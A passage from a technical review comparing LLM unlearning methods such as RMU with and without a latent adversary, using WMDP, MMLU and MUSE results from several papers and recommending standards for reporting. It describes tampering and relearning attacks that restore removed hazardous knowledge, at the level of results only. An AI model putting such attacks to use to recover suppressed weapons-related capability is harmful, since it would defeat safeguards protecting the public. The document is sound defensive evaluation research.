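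The nearest alternative in the same tables is gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain loss, which scored 57.5 on MMLU and 37 on its computer-security subject. Adding LAT to it lowered MMLU by 1.6 points and raised computer security by 9. Adding LAT to RMU lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and raised computer security by 1. Neither gain is reliable, because the subject has only 100 questions and a single score has a standard error of about 5 points. Without LAT, both methods already scored at least 20 points below the original 65 on computer security, so most of the over-forgetting came from the base method.

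The figures from Li, Zhang and colleagues also call for caution because the paper doesn't give the layer, norm budget or number of attack steps for LAT. The scores are averages over three evaluations, not three training runs. RMU's fluency score is 0.65 on both the news articles and the books, and LAT's is 0.60 on both, although the models and texts were different. That could be a coincidence, but the paper's ablation table repeats a set of baseline scores in the same way.

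### A matched rerun of RMU

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They removed WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct using RMU with and without the adversary, keeping the trained layers, retain weight, steering length, learning rate and batch size the same. The team is not fully independent, since Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also worked on the original experiments, but their involvement makes a faulty implementation less likely.

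They saved eight checkpoints from each run and reported the one with the highest unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{(W_0-W_u)-(U_0-U_u)}{W_0-0.25}$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and $U$ is utility, with the subscripts $0$ and $u$ marking values before and after unlearning. Utility is one quarter MMLU, one quarter AGIEval and one half MT-Bench. A score of 1 means the model's accuracy fell to the guessing level and it lost no utility. For plain RMU, accuracy fell by 0.44 and utility by 0.06, so $S=0.38/0.45\approx 0.84$.

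| | Original | RMU | RMU with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 70 | 26 | 32 |
| WMDP biology after the best prompt attack | 75 | 34 | 39 |
| WMDP biology after the best tampering attack | 71 | 57 | 64 |
| MMLU | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| AGIEval | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| MT-Bench | 78 | 68 | 71 |
| Unlearning score | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

*All scores except the last row multiplied by 100. A tampering attack changes the model's weights or activations.*

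The model trained with an adversary kept slightly more MMLU and wrote better answers than the one trained without it, but it forgot less. In the original experiments, the adversarial model had kept less MMLU and forgotten more. In the rerun, it had more biology knowledge after the strongest attacks, and tampering restored about as many points with the adversary (32) as without it (31).

Dividing the utility lost by the knowledge removed gives a fairer comparison. The ratio is $0.06/0.44\approx 0.14$ for plain RMU and $0.05/0.38\approx 0.13$ with the adversary. On these figures, adding the adversary barely changed the trade-off and produced a model that had forgotten less. The evidence is weak because each column is a single training run and the scores have only two decimal places. The true gap between MMLU scores reported as 59 and 60 could be anything from almost zero to two points.

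The adversary's settings may explain the weaker forgetting. Che and colleagues list the same values for both versions and give no norm budget or step count for the attack. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that too large a budget can keep RMU from reaching its target. A steering length tuned for plain RMU may also be wrong for activations under attack.

All eight checkpoints of each version are public in the LLM GAT collection, so anyone could plot retained ability against forgetting for both versions and compare them at equal forgetting without training a model.

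### Other reruns

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) added the adversary to a different base method, circuit breaking, which pushes the activations of forget texts away from their original direction. The adversary attacked six layers with four steps per update. Circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without the adversary, though the adversarial version resisted some prompt attacks better. Both versions had only minor effects on general ability.

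The researchers also found a loss in that comparison that ordinary ability scores miss. They gave the models questions about biological threats together with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, with or without the adversary, stopped the models from using the passage. The researchers count this as protection, but a biologist who wants help reading a paper might see it as a loss of ability.

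The largest effect is in the opposite direction to Sheshadri and colleagues' result. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) measured retained knowledge on MUSE Books at 14.9 after plain RMU and 46.4 after RMU with the adversary. The model trained with the adversary also scored lower on the material it was meant to forget, at 6.0 against 10.9. Taken literally, these figures mean that the adversary tripled retained knowledge while improving forgetting.

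Yan and colleagues attribute plain RMU's collapse to the random perturbations it adds to hidden states. That can't explain the gap between plain RMU and RMU with the adversary, because both steer activations towards a random target. A badly tuned plain run is a more likely cause. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, RMU scored 28 and LAT 24. The two teams' plain RMU scores differ by 13 points, over three times the 4-point gap between RMU and LAT in the second team's table.

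The starting models seem to differ too. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a retained-knowledge score of 51 for the original model, while several of Yan and colleagues' models score above 60 after a relearning attack. An unlearned model shouldn't recover to a higher score than the model it came from, so Yan and colleagues probably started with a stronger model.

Adversarial training did not protect against that attack. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 forget examples, the score for reciting the books returned to 91.9 for plain RMU and 93.9 for the adversarial version. Sheshadri and colleagues' attack used only two examples and was much weaker. Yan and colleagues also report that adversarial RMU takes about as long per step as their own method, which takes 11.2 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for gradient ascent with a retain loss on the same benchmark.

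More recent work may not include the latent adversary. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two other techniques for making NPO, RMU and a third base method harder to reverse. One is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against small changes to the weights. The paper takes its retain texts from the same field as each forget set, whereas Sheshadri's and Che's teams used Wikipedia articles, so their latent-adversary results would not belong in the same table as its figures.

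### What moves a cost when the method stays the same

Even an unmodified model's score varies between papers. Zephyr-7B scores 58.1 on MMLU in Li, Zhang and colleagues' results and 59.9 in Sheshadri and colleagues' sample of 1,000 questions. This 1.8-point difference is larger than the 1.2 points that RMU loses when the adversary is added, so a reader can't measure the adversary's effect by subtracting one team's adversarial score from another team's plain score.

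The weight on forgetting matters more. Plain RMU lost 0.7 points of MMLU in Sheshadri and colleagues' runs, 1.0 in Li, Zhang and colleagues' and 5 in Che and colleagues'. Che and colleagues used a different model, with a retain weight of 90 and a steering length of 20. The usual values for Zephyr-7B are 1,200 and 6.5. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, they multiplied the forget loss by 14, while Yuan and colleagues weighted the two losses equally. Che and colleagues' gradient-ascent model fell from 78 to 13 on MT-Bench. Adding an adversary to that run could have done little further damage to the model's writing ability, and might even have appeared to help.

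Yuan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best trade-off on MUSE, and Che and colleagues kept the best of eight. If all eight checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about 1.4 points better than a typical one. Errors within one training run are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but it is similar in size to the losses in ability being measured. The bias mostly cancels if the two versions being compared have the same number of checkpoints and the same selection rule. If one team reports its best checkpoint and another its last, the difference between their scores includes the bias.

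The rule also determines which model counts as the result. Che and colleagues' formula gives MT-Bench half of the utility weight, and by that measure the adversarial model lost less utility than plain RMU (0.05 against 0.06). Averaging only MMLU and AGIEval is also valid, and by that measure the adversarial model lost more (0.03 against 0.02).

Yan and colleagues combine their measures with a geometric mean, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. Two scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give about 0.19, and a single zero gives zero. Their version of NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation scored 0.748 on MUSE Books and 0.000 on MUSE News, mainly because of one privacy measure. Che and colleagues add and subtract their measures instead, so strong forgetting can make up for poor writing. The same model could therefore rank near the top by one formula and last by the other.

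**Measures of fluency.** Li, Zhang and colleagues use a gibberish classifier, Yuan and colleagues use n-gram entropy, and Che and colleagues use MT-Bench. The latent adversary lowered fluency by 0.05 to 0.06 on the gibberish classifier and raised it by 0.03 on MT-Bench, but these results may not conflict. The classifier only measures whether text looks like nonsense. In one of Li, Zhang and colleagues' examples, a polite statement that the model had no information about an author scored 0.95. A model that refused harmless questions could therefore score as highly fluent on the classifier but lose points on MT-Bench for being unhelpful. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses prediction loss on Wikipedia text, which doesn't involve the model's own writing.

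The measure of forgetting can also distort estimates of how much ability a model lost per point forgotten. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Some of the difference between a model at 26% and one at 32% may therefore come from how often each picks the longest option, rather than from what it knows about biology.

Yuan and colleagues' sweeps covered a single forgotten person, and results for one topic are a poor guide to results for another. In Peleg and colleagues' benchmark, the Salem witch trials are an isolated episode that a model can forget with few side effects. The Challenger disaster is harder to forget selectively because it belongs to the larger history of the space programme. A norm budget tuned on Salem could therefore damage far more neighbour knowledge when used on Challenger.

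**Seeds.** Sheshadri and colleagues trained each weapons model three times, while Che and colleagues trained theirs once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% level, a team needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each version, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Sheshadri and colleagues' MMLU scores for RMU imply an average variance of about 0.30. Detecting a one-point loss would then take about five runs per version, and a half-point loss would take 19. With so few runs, the formula is slightly optimistic.

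### The minimum a paper should report

For other teams to be able to compare its costs, a paper on adversarial unlearning needs at least the following.

1. Scores for the original model and for the plain base method, from runs with the same retain texts, loss weights, extra fine-tuning data and stopping rule as the adversarial runs.
2. The full attack settings: the loss, the layer or layers, the type and size of the norm budget, whether that budget applies to each token or the whole text, the number and size of the steps, and whether the perturbation stays on for retain texts.
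3. Ability at several levels of forgetting for both versions, or at least one comparison at equal forgetting.
4. A rule for choosing the checkpoint, fixed before the final test and applied to questions that the final test doesn't reuse.
5. MMLU overall and for the subjects nearest the forget set, plus a grade for free-form answers both near the topic and far from it.
6. The spread between training runs, and results on topics that the team did not use for tuning.
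7. Training time per update, the number of updates, and the number of tuning runs for each version.

*Deep Ignorance* offers a usable split of MMLU. It gives one score for the 53 subjects outside biology and another for high-school and college biology. It leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the hazardous questions. Unlearning is most likely to damage scores on those two subjects, so an unlearning paper should report them as a third group.

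Training the models for such a comparison takes little compute. Even in the slowest case Di Gennaro and colleagues timed, NPO with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss on the news articles, five runs of each version would take about 23 hours on one H100 GPU, not counting tuning and evaluation.
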